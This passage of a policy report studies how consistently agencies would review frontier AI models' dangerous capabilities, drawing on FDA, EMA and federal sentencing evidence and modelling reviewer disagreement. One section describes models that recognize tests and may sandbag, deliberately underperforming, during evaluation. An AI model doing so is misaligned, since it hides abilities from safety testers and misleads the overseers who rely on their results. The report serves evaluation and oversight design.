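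Both interpretations depend on rough measures. The number of reported side effects rises with the number of people who take a drug, and a long review can mean a difficult application rather than a diligent reviewer. It is also hard to credit one reviewer with a team's decision. Yang's sample is incomplete too. The career histories came from LinkedIn, where Yang found profiles for only 1,035 of the 1,738 reviewers named in the files.

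Still, there is little other evidence. Forrest and colleagues searched the peer-reviewed literature and found no study that tested whether the revolving door affects approvals. Yang's results also suggest that banning reviewers from joining drug companies would have a downside. Companies that hired more experienced former reviewers later submitted drugs with fewer reported side effects, perhaps because the new employees knew what a good application looks like.

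### The FDA and the European regulator

Companies often submit the same drug to the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which is the closest drug review comes to duplicate review. Kashoki and colleagues, a team from both agencies, compared the agencies' decisions on 107 applications from 2014 to 2016. The first decisions matched in 91 percent of cases. In eight cases the FDA at first turned down a drug that the EMA approved, and in one case the reverse happened, according to the regulatory affairs society RAPS. Agreement rose to 98 percent after companies resubmitted their applications or asked for a re-examination, according to a legal commentary by Paquet. The agencies still disagreed on two drugs, which only the EMA approved.

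This is much higher agreement than the NeurIPS committees reached on conference papers. However, companies test drugs for years before applying and abandon most of the weak ones, so most applications succeed. Two agencies that each approved 90 percent of drugs at random would still agree on 82 percent of them.

The agencies agree less when they have less evidence. Both have programs for promising drugs still in development, and *Considering Global Development?* compares their answers to 176 requests for the same products. They agreed on 112, or 64 percent, which is only moderately more than the 43 to 50 percent expected if each agency had granted the same number of requests at random.

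The researchers looked up the reasons for 58 of the splits, and some were reasonable. In 13 cases, the main cause was that the two programs had different policies. In four others, different treatments were already available in the two regions. But the company had given the agencies different data in only seven of the 58, so much of the disagreement came from how experts read the same material. Like these early reviewers, capability reviewers have to judge what a new product might do before there is much experience of it.

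Regulators may reach the same decision for different reasons. *FDA first to global follow-on* examines cancer drugs that the FDA approved through a faster route and other regulators approved later. In 19 of 28 European approvals, the EMA relied on the same main trials as the FDA but differed in at least one part of its analysis. Comparing only the final decisions would miss these differences.

The FDA and EMA did reach different decisions on the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab. The company had stopped both of its large trials early because they seemed unlikely to succeed, and later analyses gave inconsistent results. The drug did clear amyloid plaques from the brain. The FDA accepted this as a sign of likely benefit and approved the drug in 2021, against the recommendation of its advisory committee. According to *Comparison of drug approvals of the FDA and EMA*, the EMA saw too little evidence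 that removing plaques helps patients and also had safety concerns. The agencies disagreed about whether plaque data should count, so more of it would not have resolved the disagreement.

Forrest and colleagues describe a study in which senior regulators from both agencies attributed some of their differences over cancer drugs to the FDA's greater tolerance of risk. Aducanumab fits that explanation. The 2014–2016 figures fit it less well, since the FDA was the one that refused approval in eight of the nine cases where the agencies initially disagreed. An agency can be lenient about one kind of evidence and strict about another, which is pattern noise on a larger scale. A single label such as "risk-tolerant" would not describe that variation.

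### Large and experienced companies

If the FDA favors some companies over others, large and experienced ones are the most likely to benefit. Forrest and colleagues review the main studies, which disagree. Olson found that in 1990–1992 the FDA reviewed drugs faster when they came from larger companies, companies that spent more on research, or companies that had submitted more applications. Carpenter and various coauthors, using data from much longer periods, found that company characteristics had little or no influence. Kim, who studied 1990–2004, found that companies with high scientific standing got faster approval, even after adjusting for size, experience and political contributions.

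A large company's advantage has three competing explanations. The company may submit better applications and answer questions sooner, as FDA officials suggested to GAO. Reviewers may know the company and trust its work. Or they may be doing it a favor, perhaps because it has political influence.

Favor is the explanation with the least support. Olson found that foreign companies got faster reviews than American ones, which is hard to explain by influence in Washington. Carpenter and colleagues found no evidence that politically active companies gained more from the 1992 fee law. Trust is a more convincing explanation, because the advantage Kim found was larger when reviewers faced more uncertainty, such as with a new type of drug. It is less obvious why good applications alone would produce that pattern.

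When drug reviewers rely on trust, they treat companies unequally, though not corruptly. A new company with an equally good drug waits longer because reviewers don't know it yet. Officials who review frontier models without a threshold face similar pressure to rely on trust.

Olson also found that these advantages shrank after 1992. Deadlines may have made reviews fairer, since reviewers could no longer leave an unfamiliar company's application until last. But if nearly all reviews finish close to their target dates, a trusted company's advantage may no longer show up in review times and could continue in other forms, such as fewer requests for data or a better chance of first-round approval. Ten of the 15 studies that Forrest and colleagues found used speed as a main outcome, so this possibility is largely untested. The literature is also narrow, since Carpenter or Olson led eight of the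 15 studies.

Carpenter and colleagues found that the first drug of its kind gets the fastest review and that later ones wait longer, regardless of the company's size or experience. They argue that the FDA is responding to pressure from patients who have no treatment yet. Carpenter had earlier found faster reviews for drugs that treat diseases with wealthy patient groups and more media coverage. Two companies with comparable drugs can therefore get different treatment because of when they applied or how well organized their patients are, even if no one at the FDA favors either company.

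### What deadlines do

After the 1992 law took effect, approvals began to cluster just before the target dates. Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2012 that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, including new warnings and withdrawals. They concluded that deadlines may push reviewers to decide before they have finished checking. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that a separate study of 222 drugs approved from 2001 to 2010 also found more safety problems among those approved near a deadline.

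Rushed reviews are a plausible explanation, and the patent evidence on time pressure supports this. But difficult drugs also take longer to review, so they are more likely to reach the deadline and might have caused more problems even with unlimited time. Adjusting for priority status and novelty would only partly account for this difference in difficulty.

A deadline doesn't necessarily favor approval, either. Any decision meets the FDA's target, so a reviewer who runs out of time can send the company a list of deficiencies instead of approving the drug. Both studies looked at the later safety of approved drugs, so they would miss good drugs that the FDA sent back in a hurry. In American model review, by contrast, running out of time favors release.

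It is also unclear how much of the FDA's increase in speed came from deadlines. Carpenter and colleagues estimated that every 100 additional staff cut approval times by 3.3 months, and they credited most of the improvement to hiring. Olson found that the fee program cut average review times by 34 percent beyond what the extra resources explained. If Carpenter and colleagues are right, an agency could get most of the increase in speed by hiring, without deadlines.

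### Faster reviews for chosen companies

The FDA has long issued vouchers for faster review, and for most of that time companies earned them by meeting set conditions. Under the older programs, a company that wins approval for a drug against a tropical disease, a rare childhood disease or certain public health threats can receive a voucher. It can then get a six-month review of a different drug, whatever that drug treats. GAO counted seven such uses among applications from fiscal years 2014 to 2018. The second drug may not be urgent, which is odd, but any company that meets the conditions can qualify.

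In June 2025 the FDA announced a different kind of voucher, the Commissioner's National Priority Voucher. The agency promises to review drugs in one or two months, instead of the usual ten to twelve, for companies it selects for supporting national priorities. It named the first nine recipients that October. Some of the criteria, such as moving production to the United States, have nothing to do with whether a drug works. Officials can have good reasons for wanting that, but using it as a criterion makes the speed of a scientific review depend partly on their opinion of the company.

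Such vouchers would be easy to miss in the usual statistics. If the FDA bases the recorded target date on the shorter period, an analysis like GAO's will adjust for it, and a division that rushes the chosen companies' drugs will look as consistent as one that treats all companies alike.

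## How much variation to expect in capability review

Unlike drug reviewers, who read the same trial results, AI testers produce much of their own evidence, so two teams can disagree about what a model can do before either considers whether its abilities are dangerous. No government has published enough repeated reviews to show how often this happens. But researchers have good measurements of how much a model's score depends on how testers run the test, and we can use them with simple probability to make a rough forecast. Two competent teams should nearly always agree about models far from the threshold and disagree about a quarter to a half of those close to it.

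### Test setup

To test a model, testers connect it to a harness, the software that passes it each task, supplies its tools and determines what it can remember from one step to the next. The choice of harness greatly affects scores on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of puzzle games whose rules players have to work out for themselves. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 percent with a harness adapted to its developer's software and 70.3 percent with the standard one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 and 49.8 percent, respectively.

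The standard harness keeps only the notes a model chooses to write. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between moves and summarizes long conversations instead of cutting them off. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the organization behind the benchmark, gives results for an earlier model at six levels of reasoning effort. This setting controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

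| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The effort setting changed the score by 45 points in one harness and by 3 in the adapted harness. A team that had used only the adapted harness would think the setting hardly mattered and might not record it.

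The choice of harness can also change which companies' models officials hold. Claude Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness with 81.2 percent. If officials held every model that scored above 75 percent on a test like this, they would hold Anthropic's model and release OpenAI's and Google's based on the standard harness. With adapted harnesses, they would hold all three.

ARC Prize now reports both scores because the standard harness is better for comparing companies, while the adapted one better reflects what a paying customer can do with the model. A safety reviewer should probably care more about the adapted score, since an attacker will use whatever works best. But adapted harnesses depend on each developer's own features, so a model could look safer because its developer gave the testers less help.

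Test settings can change a score enough to surprise even the model's developer. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff investigated a poor result for GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. Keeping the reasoning and summarizing the record raised the score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 percent.

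OpenAI looked for the fault because the low score was embarrassing. In a capability review, a low score is good news for developers, so they have little reason to tell testers that the harness is limiting the model's performance. Such errors will therefore tend to make models look safer than they are, and testers will have to find most of them without help.

Mixing harnesses also distorts comparisons over time. Sol had scored 7.8 percent on the full benchmark, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra with a score of 99.9 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that Astra scored only 62.7 percent on the benchmark's own software. By that measure, about 37 of the 92 points between the two models came from the change of harness, and the other 55 are still a large improvement.

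Remembering earlier moves is unusually important in these puzzle games, so the harness may matter less in tests of hacking or biology. For hacking, there is better evidence about another choice testers make.

### Elicitation budget

Testers limit how much work a model may do on a task, usually by capping the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that it reads and writes. *More compute, more capability*, by Britain's AI Security Institute, measures how models' hacking ability changes when testers raise that limit. It expresses ability as a time horizon, the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the best models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the horizon from about 2 hours to about 14.

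That sevenfold difference is 2.8 doublings. AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller limit, that the horizon of the best models doubles every 4.7 months, so the choice of limit makes as much difference as about 13 months of progress. With the larger limit, the horizon has been growing about 60 percent faster, which would reduce the figure to about eight months. Both figures are longer than the three-to-six-month lead over Chinese models that Khanna's letter mentions. An official who compared one company's model tested with a large limit to another's tested with a small one could easily rank them in the wrong order.

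A low token limit affects the longest tasks first, which matter most for safety. One of AISI's simulated attacks on a company network, The Last Ones, would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A team that always stopped at 10 million would have consistently but wrongly concluded that models can't do it. The problem grows with each generation because newer models gain more from a larger budget.

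Besides tokens, a test's budget includes the number of answers a model may submit and the feedback it receives. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) examined up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with limits ten to a thousand times the usual ones on the five they tested under matched conditions. Letting a model submit more than one answer improved results on all five. Telling it whether each answer was right helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, and SWE-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks. Extra tokens did little on a medical benchmark, where a model has no way to check its own work. If a rule fixed only the number of tokens, two teams could still differ on everything else. McFadyen and colleagues also warn that matched conditions make comparisons fairer but don't guarantee that testers have brought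 out all that each model can do.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that both the institute and Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking abilities, found that large budgets were needed.

Developers' written policies don't specify how much effort to put into testing either. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) grades one in which the company promises to test models with fine-tuning (further training on the dangerous task), outside tools and teams of cooperating models, using resources matched to those of plausible attackers. The policy scored 75 percent on this item. The graders wanted the company to state what resources it thought attackers had and how much computing it used for fine-tuning. Without those details, two testers could follow the policy faithfully and put in very different amounts of effort.

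### Sampling error

Models choose their words partly at random, so the same team can run the same test twice and get different results. McFadyen and colleagues report that AISI gave each model five attempts at each of its cyber tasks. Suppose a model has a 30 percent chance of completing a simulated attack on any one attempt. The chance of at least one success in five is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

If a single success counts as proof of the ability, two teams that each make five attempts will disagree in 2 × 0.83 × 0.17, or 28 percent, of cases. With ten attempts each, that falls to about 5 percent. Making more attempts is an easy way to reduce this kind of disagreement, but it takes a lot of compute when each attempt uses tens of millions of tokens.

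The choice of tasks adds more variation. AISI notes that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the collection of tasks. Two teams that use different short lists of tasks could therefore rank the same two models in opposite orders.

Tests can also be too easy to separate the strongest models. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 completed nearly all of AISI's longest tasks, so AISI could put only a loose upper limit on their time horizons. Because the longest task would take a person 12 hours, the 14-hour estimate probably involves some extrapolation. Two teams using such a test would agree that a model had passed everything, but they would have to guess how much more it could do.

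### Unequal access

Testers also depend on developers for access, above all to versions of models without safeguards. AISI had such versions of three OpenAI models when it tested them on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The network's designers had not planted a way in, so the models had to find one themselves (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

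A team with only the public versions could not have told whether a model that refused to attack the network would have succeeded had it tried. If one company supplies the unrestricted version and another doesn't, the more cooperative company's model will look more dangerous.

A company whose models testers happen to examine first will also face more scrutiny. AISI's December results on Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models, though AISI expects to try other developers' models in the future. The results don't show that Anthropic's or Google's best models are less capable of breaking in.

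Two tests of a model with the same name may cover different versions of it. Anthropic gave AISI two checkpoints, or saved versions, of Mythos Preview. According to McFadyen and colleagues, the newer one was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated networks at the time. If one agency had tested the older checkpoint and another the newer one, they might have disagreed without either making a mistake.

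Capability reviews also vary with testers' access to a model's weights and reasoning. With the weights, testers can retrain a model to stop refusing or to get better at a dangerous task. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, but testers need the developer's help with a closed one. The adapted harness in the ARC-AGI-3 tests lets a model reuse its private reasoning, but outside testers can't read it. When a model fails, they don't know whether it lacked the ability, misread the task or chose not to try.

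### Models that recognize tests

The last of those possibilities is a problem because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently than it would in real use. It might be more careful than usual, or perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, lists sandbagging among the things users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about. That is one commentator's impression of everyday use, and doesn't establish that the model has hidden an ability from safety testers.

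Reviews could be less consistent if a model recognizes that it is being tested. A team that tests the model in a realistic company network may see different behavior than a team that uses an obviously artificial exercise. If every reviewer uses the artificial exercise, they will all see the same misleading result, and adding more reviewers won't help.

### Comparisons between evaluators

National institutes have tested models together several times. In November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a trial run on a single model, described in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. A second exercise, described in *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), covered testing in different languages. A third, in July 2025, covered AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools.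 AISI's *International joint testing exercise* lists nine participants, including Britain, Japan and the European Commission but not the United States. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

The institutes used these exercises to work out common methods, which should make their later tests more alike. But like the joint assessment of Kimi K3, the exercises don't show how often separate teams would disagree.

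The work on GPT-5.6 Sol comes closer to an independent comparison, although the dispute was about a puzzle benchmark. OpenAI and ARC Prize both had competent staff and ran the same model on the same games, but they got 38 and 13 percent. The difference was easy to explain once OpenAI compared the two harnesses, so agencies that keep full records of their setups should be able to resolve many of their disagreements.

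Disagreements about what a result means will be harder to resolve. Nobody seems to have published a noise audit of experts grading the biological or cyber risk of AI models. The nearest evidence comes from other fields. For example, the best guesses of seven wildlife disease experts differed by about 100 percent.

### Estimating disagreement

How often would two reviews lead to different decisions? Suppose that a model's true risk lies a distance d from the threshold, on either side. Each review measures that risk with a random error, which follows a bell curve with standard deviation s. A single review puts the model on the correct side of the threshold with probability

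p = Φ(d/s)

where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution, which gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a certain point. Two independent reviews disagree when one is right and the other wrong, which can happen in two ways:

chance of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

For a model exactly at the threshold, p is 0.5 and the reviews disagree half the time. At one standard deviation from the threshold, p is 0.84 and they disagree 27 percent of the time. At two standard deviations, p is 0.98 and they disagree 4 percent of the time.

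Suppose a regime holds any model with a hacking time horizon above eight hours. Suppose also that differences in budget, harness and luck typically lead a team to estimate half or double the true figure, so s is one doubling. This is an assumption, but a modest one, since the budget alone moved AISI's estimate by 2.8 doublings. Under these assumptions, two teams would reach opposite decisions half the time on a model whose true horizon is 8 hours, 27 percent of the time if it is 4 or 16 hours, and 4 percent of the time if it is 2 or 32 hours.

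If horizons double every 4.7 months, a developer's models will take about nine months to go from 4 hours to 16. There is at least a 27 percent chance that two independent teams will disagree about any model the developer submits during those months. Every leading developer will go through such a period, and they may do so only a few months apart.

### What a panel can fix

An agency can reduce random error by having several people review each model. Suppose each panel has three independent reviewers and decides by majority vote. The chance that the panel is right is

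p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

At a distance of one standard deviation, this is 0.93, so two such panels disagree 13 percent of the time, half as often as two single reviewers.

Averaging the three scores works better than taking a vote. The error of an average of three has a standard deviation of s/√3, so the panel is right with probability Φ(1.73), or 0.96, and two panels disagree 8 percent of the time. A vote treats a score barely over the threshold the same as one far over it, while an average takes the difference into account. However, a single extreme score can pull the average across the threshold.

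These improvements depend on the reviewers making separate errors. In practice, a panel often judges the results of a single test. Suppose that half of the error variance comes from that test and half from the individual reviewers. Averaging three scores divides only the second half by three:

s²/2 + s²/6 = 2s²/3

The panel is now right with probability 0.89, and disagrees 20 percent of the time with another panel that has run its own test. Even with an unlimited number of reviewers on each panel, the two would disagree 14 percent of the time.

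| Distance from the threshold | Single reviewers | Majority of three | Average of three | Average of three who share a test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5s | 43% | 35% | 31% | 39% |
| s | 27% | 13% | 8% | 20% |
| 1.5s | 12% | 3% | 1% | 6% |
| 2s | 4% | under 1% | under 1% | 1% |

At a distance of one standard deviation, if both panels use the same test, they will disagree less often, about 10.5 percent of the time. But each panel is still wrong 11 percent of the time, and the chance that both are wrong rises from about 1 percent to 6 percent. An agency that standardized its test and then measured only disagreement would see a large improvement, although its decisions would be no more accurate.

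An agency with enough staff for three reviews should therefore have each reviewer, or each small team, run a different test. At best, this gives the 8 percent in the table rather than the 20 percent. The gain will be smaller if all the tests have the same weakness, such as too low a token limit.

### From one model to a year of reviews

Overall disagreement depends on how many models lie close to the threshold. Suppose that models' true risks follow a bell curve centered on the threshold, with a standard deviation σ. The correlation between two teams' scores, ρ, is σ²/(σ² + s²), and the share of models on which they split is

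arccos(ρ)/π

with the angle in radians. If models differ from one another twice as much as reviewers' errors do, so that σ = 2s, the correlation is 0.8 and the teams split on 20 percent of models. If σ = s, they split on 33 percent. At the 2014 NeurIPS conference, the spread in papers' quality was a little smaller than the noise in a single reviewer's scores, so 33 percent isn't an unreasonable figure for single reviewers.

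This assumes that each team holds half of the models. Holds are likely to be much rarer, and most models will lie well below the threshold. If each team holds one model in ten and the correlation is still 0.8, they will disagree on only 9 percent of models, but one team would release 44 percent of the models that the other held. In a year with 20 reviews and two holds, a second team would probably have released about one of the two held models. High overall agreement would hide this, as it did with the ethics flags at NeurIPS.

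### Measured and assumed inputs

The percentages above follow from the formulas, but some of the inputs have much better support than others.

| Input | Status | Basis or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The harness can change a score by 30 points or more | Measured | ARC Prize's results, on puzzle games only |
| The token limit can change a hacking time horizon sevenfold | Measured | AISI's cyber tasks |
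| One team's error is typically one doubling of the time horizon | Assumed | No agency has published repeated independent reviews |
| Errors follow a bell curve | Assumed | Large mistakes may be more common |
| Reviewers work independently | Assumed | Agencies share staff, tests and opinions |
| Half of a panel's error comes from a shared test | Assumed | The true share could be much higher or lower |
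| Models' distances from the threshold | Assumed | The American threshold, if there is one, is not public |

The bell curve is probably the most misleading assumption for clear cases. It implies that large errors are very rare, but a faulty harness or an overly low token limit can completely hide a dangerous ability. The 4 percent at two standard deviations is therefore probably too low. The general pattern is more reliable than any of the numbers, because almost any kind of random error will cause more splits near the threshold than far from it.

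### What raises or lowers variation

New standards increase disagreement because each reviewer has to decide what the words mean. Precedents would help, because a team could judge whether a model is more dangerous than the last one the agency held, but the United States has only two public holds and no published reasoning for either. Involving several agencies adds to the disagreement, since the NSA and CAISI may place the same model on different sides of the threshold because they disagree about the threshold's purpose. The formula doesn't include that kind of disagreement, which would continue even if both teams measured perfectly.

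Other features of model review reduce variation. Patent applicants face about 8,000 examiners, whereas a few dozen specialists may test every frontier model in a country. These specialists can discuss hard cases and will remember how they handled earlier ones. Decisions are usually collective, as at the FDA, though this only helps if reviewers form their opinions separately rather than waiting to hear what their director thinks.

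Disagreement within an American testing team is likely to be fairly low, but disagreement between agencies is likely to be high, at least until the agencies settle on a common threshold. Two developers could therefore get different treatment because different agencies led the reviews of their models, even if each agency was consistent.

Low disagreement within a team doesn't rule out unfairness to a company either. Suppose a team's random scoring errors have a standard deviation of s, and the team distrusts one developer and scores its models as riskier than they are by s. A safe model that lies s below the threshold should have a 16 percent chance of a hold, but the chance is 50 percent if the model comes from the distrusted developer. If the team had the same bias but made no random errors, it would hold that developer's model every time and release an identical one from a rival every time.

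A review team could treat developers inconsistently without falsifying any scores. It could give a distrusted company's model 50 million tokens per task and a rival's model 2.5 million, perhaps just because it was more worried about the first. Both results would be accurate reports of what the testers saw, but the first model could look about seven times as capable.

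## Writing a standard rubric

A rubric is a written guide that sets out what to assess, on what scale, and what each score means. In capability review, it would connect the test results to the decision about release, and the American regime has nothing public that does this. A rubric can make two reviewers who see the same results more likely to decide the same way, and it can stop a team from testing one company's model much harder than another's. It won't stop a test from giving a different result on a second run.

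### Building the rubric

An agency should start with a few dimensions that don't overlap. If finding software flaws and exploiting them are separate dimensions, a model that is good at hacking will score on both, and the rubric will count one ability twice, much as DiMasi and colleagues credited FDA divisions twice for priority drugs. Extra dimensions also give reviewers more chances to disagree. If two reviewers have a 90 percent chance of agreeing on each dimension, independently of the others, they will agree on every dimension 73 percent of the time when there are three, but only 35 percent when there are ten.

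Each score should correspond to something a tester can observe. If a scale runs from "low" to "severe" cyber risk, each reviewer has to decide what the words mean. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, rates five signs from 0 to 2. A heart rate of at least 100 beats a minute scores 2, a slower one scores 1, and no heartbeat scores 0. Two doctors can agree on the heart rate score without agreeing on what a healthy baby is.

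Scores are comparable only if testers put similar effort into every model, since the token limit alone can change a measured time horizon sevenfold. The rubric should therefore fix the token limit, the number of attempts, and the hours that experts spend trying to get past the safeguards. If a team is worried about one model and tests it further, it should report the extra results separately, so that they don't raise that model's score relative to the others. The rubric also needs a rule for missing evidence. If a developer doesn't supply a version without safeguards, reviewers shouldn't score the untested ability as zero, because that would reward the developer for withholding that version.

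Reviewers should score alone, one dimension at a time, before anyone discusses the model. Otherwise one frightening result can raise the scores on everything else, and the most senior person can sway the others. *Noise* recommends the same order for hiring, with interviewers rating each quality separately and forming an overall view only at the end. The agency should keep the first scores so that it can see, without extra work, how much its reviewers disagree.

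A stated rule then turns the scores into a decision. An average can hide one very dangerous ability behind several harmless ones, while letting the highest score decide gives a developer no credit for strong safeguards. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024), which is about companies' safety policies, suggests multiplying three weighted categories so that a low score in any of them is costly. Multiplying does achieve that, but the weights have no effect. With E, A and S for the three categories,

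(w₁ × E) × (w₂ × A) × (w₃ × S) = (w₁w₂w₃) × (E × A × S)

and since w₁w₂w₃ is the same for every company, changing the weights can't change the ranking. (Raising each category to a power would work.) An agency that tried its rule on some old models first would notice a mistake like this.

Officials should be able to depart from the rubric's result, but only if they write down which fact the rubric leaves out and why it matters. The agency can then count the departures and check whether they favor particular companies.

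The FDA's benefit-risk framework is looser. Reviewers write about the same four subjects for every drug: the condition, the current treatments, the benefits, and the risks and how to manage them. For each subject, they record the evidence and uncertainties, then their conclusions and reasons. This makes the reasoning of different divisions easier to compare, but because the framework has no weights or scores, two divisions can agree on every entry and still decide differently.

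### One model under two standards

Suppose a developer submits a model called Kestrel. With its safeguards off, Kestrel broke into a fully patched practice network in three of ten attempts. It also found a previously unknown flaw in widely used software and wrote a working exploit for it. With the safeguards on, testers got Kestrel to write every step of an attack, but only across six separate conversations, and they had to combine the steps themselves.

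A vague standard requires reviewers to hold any model that "poses a serious risk of enabling cyberattacks". The first reviewer holds Kestrel because it can break into a patched network. The second releases it because it succeeds only three times in ten and the public version won't carry out an attack. They disagree about whether that success rate is high enough to hold the model, and about whether to judge what the model can do or what a customer could get it to do. The standard doesn't cover either question, so the next two reviewers may have the same argument about another company's model.

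An anchored standard ties each score to an observable result:

| Score | Attacking a network, safeguards off | Exploiting unknown flaws, safeguards off | Getting past the safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never breaks in | Finds no flaws | Experts fail in 40 hours |
| 1 | Breaks into a weakly defended network | Finds a flaw but can't exploit it | Experts get separate steps of an attack |
| 2 | Breaks into a fully patched network | Exploits a flaw in widely used software | Experts get a complete attack |
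| 3 | Breaks in despite active defenders | Exploits critical flaws in several hardened systems | Experts get most of what they ask for, or users can remove the safeguards |

Testers give the model ten attempts of 50 million tokens each, and one success is enough. The first two scores reflect much the same skill, so the total is the higher of those two plus the third. A total of 4 or more means a hold.

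Both reviewers now give Kestrel a 2 in each of the first two columns, but they disagree about the third. The first reviewer considers the six conversations a complete attack, which makes the total 4 and holds the model. The second considers them separate steps, which makes the total 3 and releases it.

So reviewers using the anchored standard can still reach opposite decisions, but they now disagree only about the word "complete", which the agency can define. It might rule that an attack is complete if someone with no security training could run it without adding anything. Kestrel would then score 1 and go on sale, and the same definition would apply to the next developer. No rubric can determine whether 4 is the right total for a hold, because that depends on how much risk the public should accept.

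### Evidence from federal sentencing

The best-documented attempt to use written rules to make officials more consistent is in the US federal courts. In the early 1970s, researchers sent identical case files to 50 judges. *Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) reports that the sentences for one defendant ranged from 3 years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine. Later researchers found that much of the spread arose because the judges made different assumptions about how long the defendant would serve before parole. Capability reviewers could disagree for a similar reason if some expect a high score to lead to a forced withdrawal and others expect a two-week delay.

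Congress responded with guidelines that took effect in November 1987. A judge scored the seriousness of the crime and the offender's record separately, then used the two scores to look up a sentencing range in a grid of 258 boxes. The top of each range was at most 25 percent above the bottom. Judges could depart from the range if the defendant had helped prosecutors and the prosecutors agreed, or if they could show that the case was unusual.

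Anderson and colleagues compared the same judges before and after the change, in courts that assigned cases at random. The expected gap between two typical judges' average sentences fell from 17 percent in 1986–87 to 11 percent in 1988–93. Measured in months, the gap fell less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences got longer. The average sentence, calculated from these figures, rose from about 29 months to about 35. *Have Inter-Judge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2013) describes a study by Hofer and colleagues that also found a decline. The judge's identity explained 2.32 percent of the variation in sentences in 1984–85 and 1.24 percent in 1994–95.

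In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled in *United States v. Booker* that the guidelines could only be advisory, and in 2007 it limited how closely appeals courts could check sentences. Yang, a legal scholar (not the Yang who wrote the FDA thesis), linked over 600,000 defendants to their judges. A judge one standard deviation harsher than average added 2.6 months to a sentence before *Booker* and 5.3 months after the 2007 rulings.

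Yang's figures measure the difference between one judge and the average, while Anderson and colleagues measure the difference between two judges. If judges' harshness follows a bell curve, two judges differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, so Yang's figures correspond to gaps of about 2.9 and 6.0 months. The second gap is larger than the one before the guidelines existed. The comparison is rough because the studies cover different courts and cases, but it suggests that making the guidelines optional undid most or all of the progress.

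Judges used their new freedom very differently. Yang cites a study of ten Boston judges. Some kept sentencing below the guideline range in about 16 percent of cases, as they had before *Booker*, while others raised their rate to as much as 53 percent. An advisory rubric for AI models could add to the noise in the same way, because some reviewers would follow it and others wouldn't. It is unclear how much of the increase came from the guidelines becoming advisory and how much from weaker appeals, so an agency that wants a binding rubric will probably need someone to enforce it.

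Consistency isn't the only goal. In a 2010 survey, 75 percent of federal trial judges thought the advisory system served the purposes of sentencing best, and 3 percent preferred the mandatory one. Judges may like having more power, but they also see details of a case that a grid leaves out.

### Developers' own thresholds

Writers of a government rubric wouldn't have to start from nothing. Most leading developers have published safety frameworks, which usually include thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024), by the evaluation organization METR, sets twelve of them side by side. These were some of the cyber thresholds in its December 2025 update:

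| Developer | The model crosses the threshold if it... |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High" level) | automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits flaws that matter in practice |
| Meta | breaks into a fully patched company network from start to finish, cheaply or quickly (one of several thresholds) |
| Amazon | gives a moderately skilled person substantial help, beyond public tools, in finding and exploiting valuable flaws |
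| Google DeepMind | helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Magic | cuts an expert attacker's costs at least tenfold, among other conditions |
| Anthropic | (no threshold yet; the company was still investigating) |
| xAI | (no threshold yet; the company relied on the model's refusals) |

Some of these policies have since changed, and Anthropic replaced its own in February 2026, but the list shows how much reasonable definitions can differ. Meta's threshold concerns what a model does on its own, so a test on a simulated network is direct evidence. Amazon's concerns how much the model helps a person, which calls for an experiment with human volunteers. A model could cross one threshold and not the other, or testers could have the evidence to judge only one.

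Amazon's threshold also shifts as public tools improve, because it counts only the help a model gives beyond them. Once one company releases a powerful model, a rival's equally powerful model adds little and may not cross the threshold. A government that copied this wording would treat the first developer to release such a model more strictly than the next. OpenAI's biological threshold avoids this problem by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021, a baseline that will look increasingly artificial but is the same for every developer.

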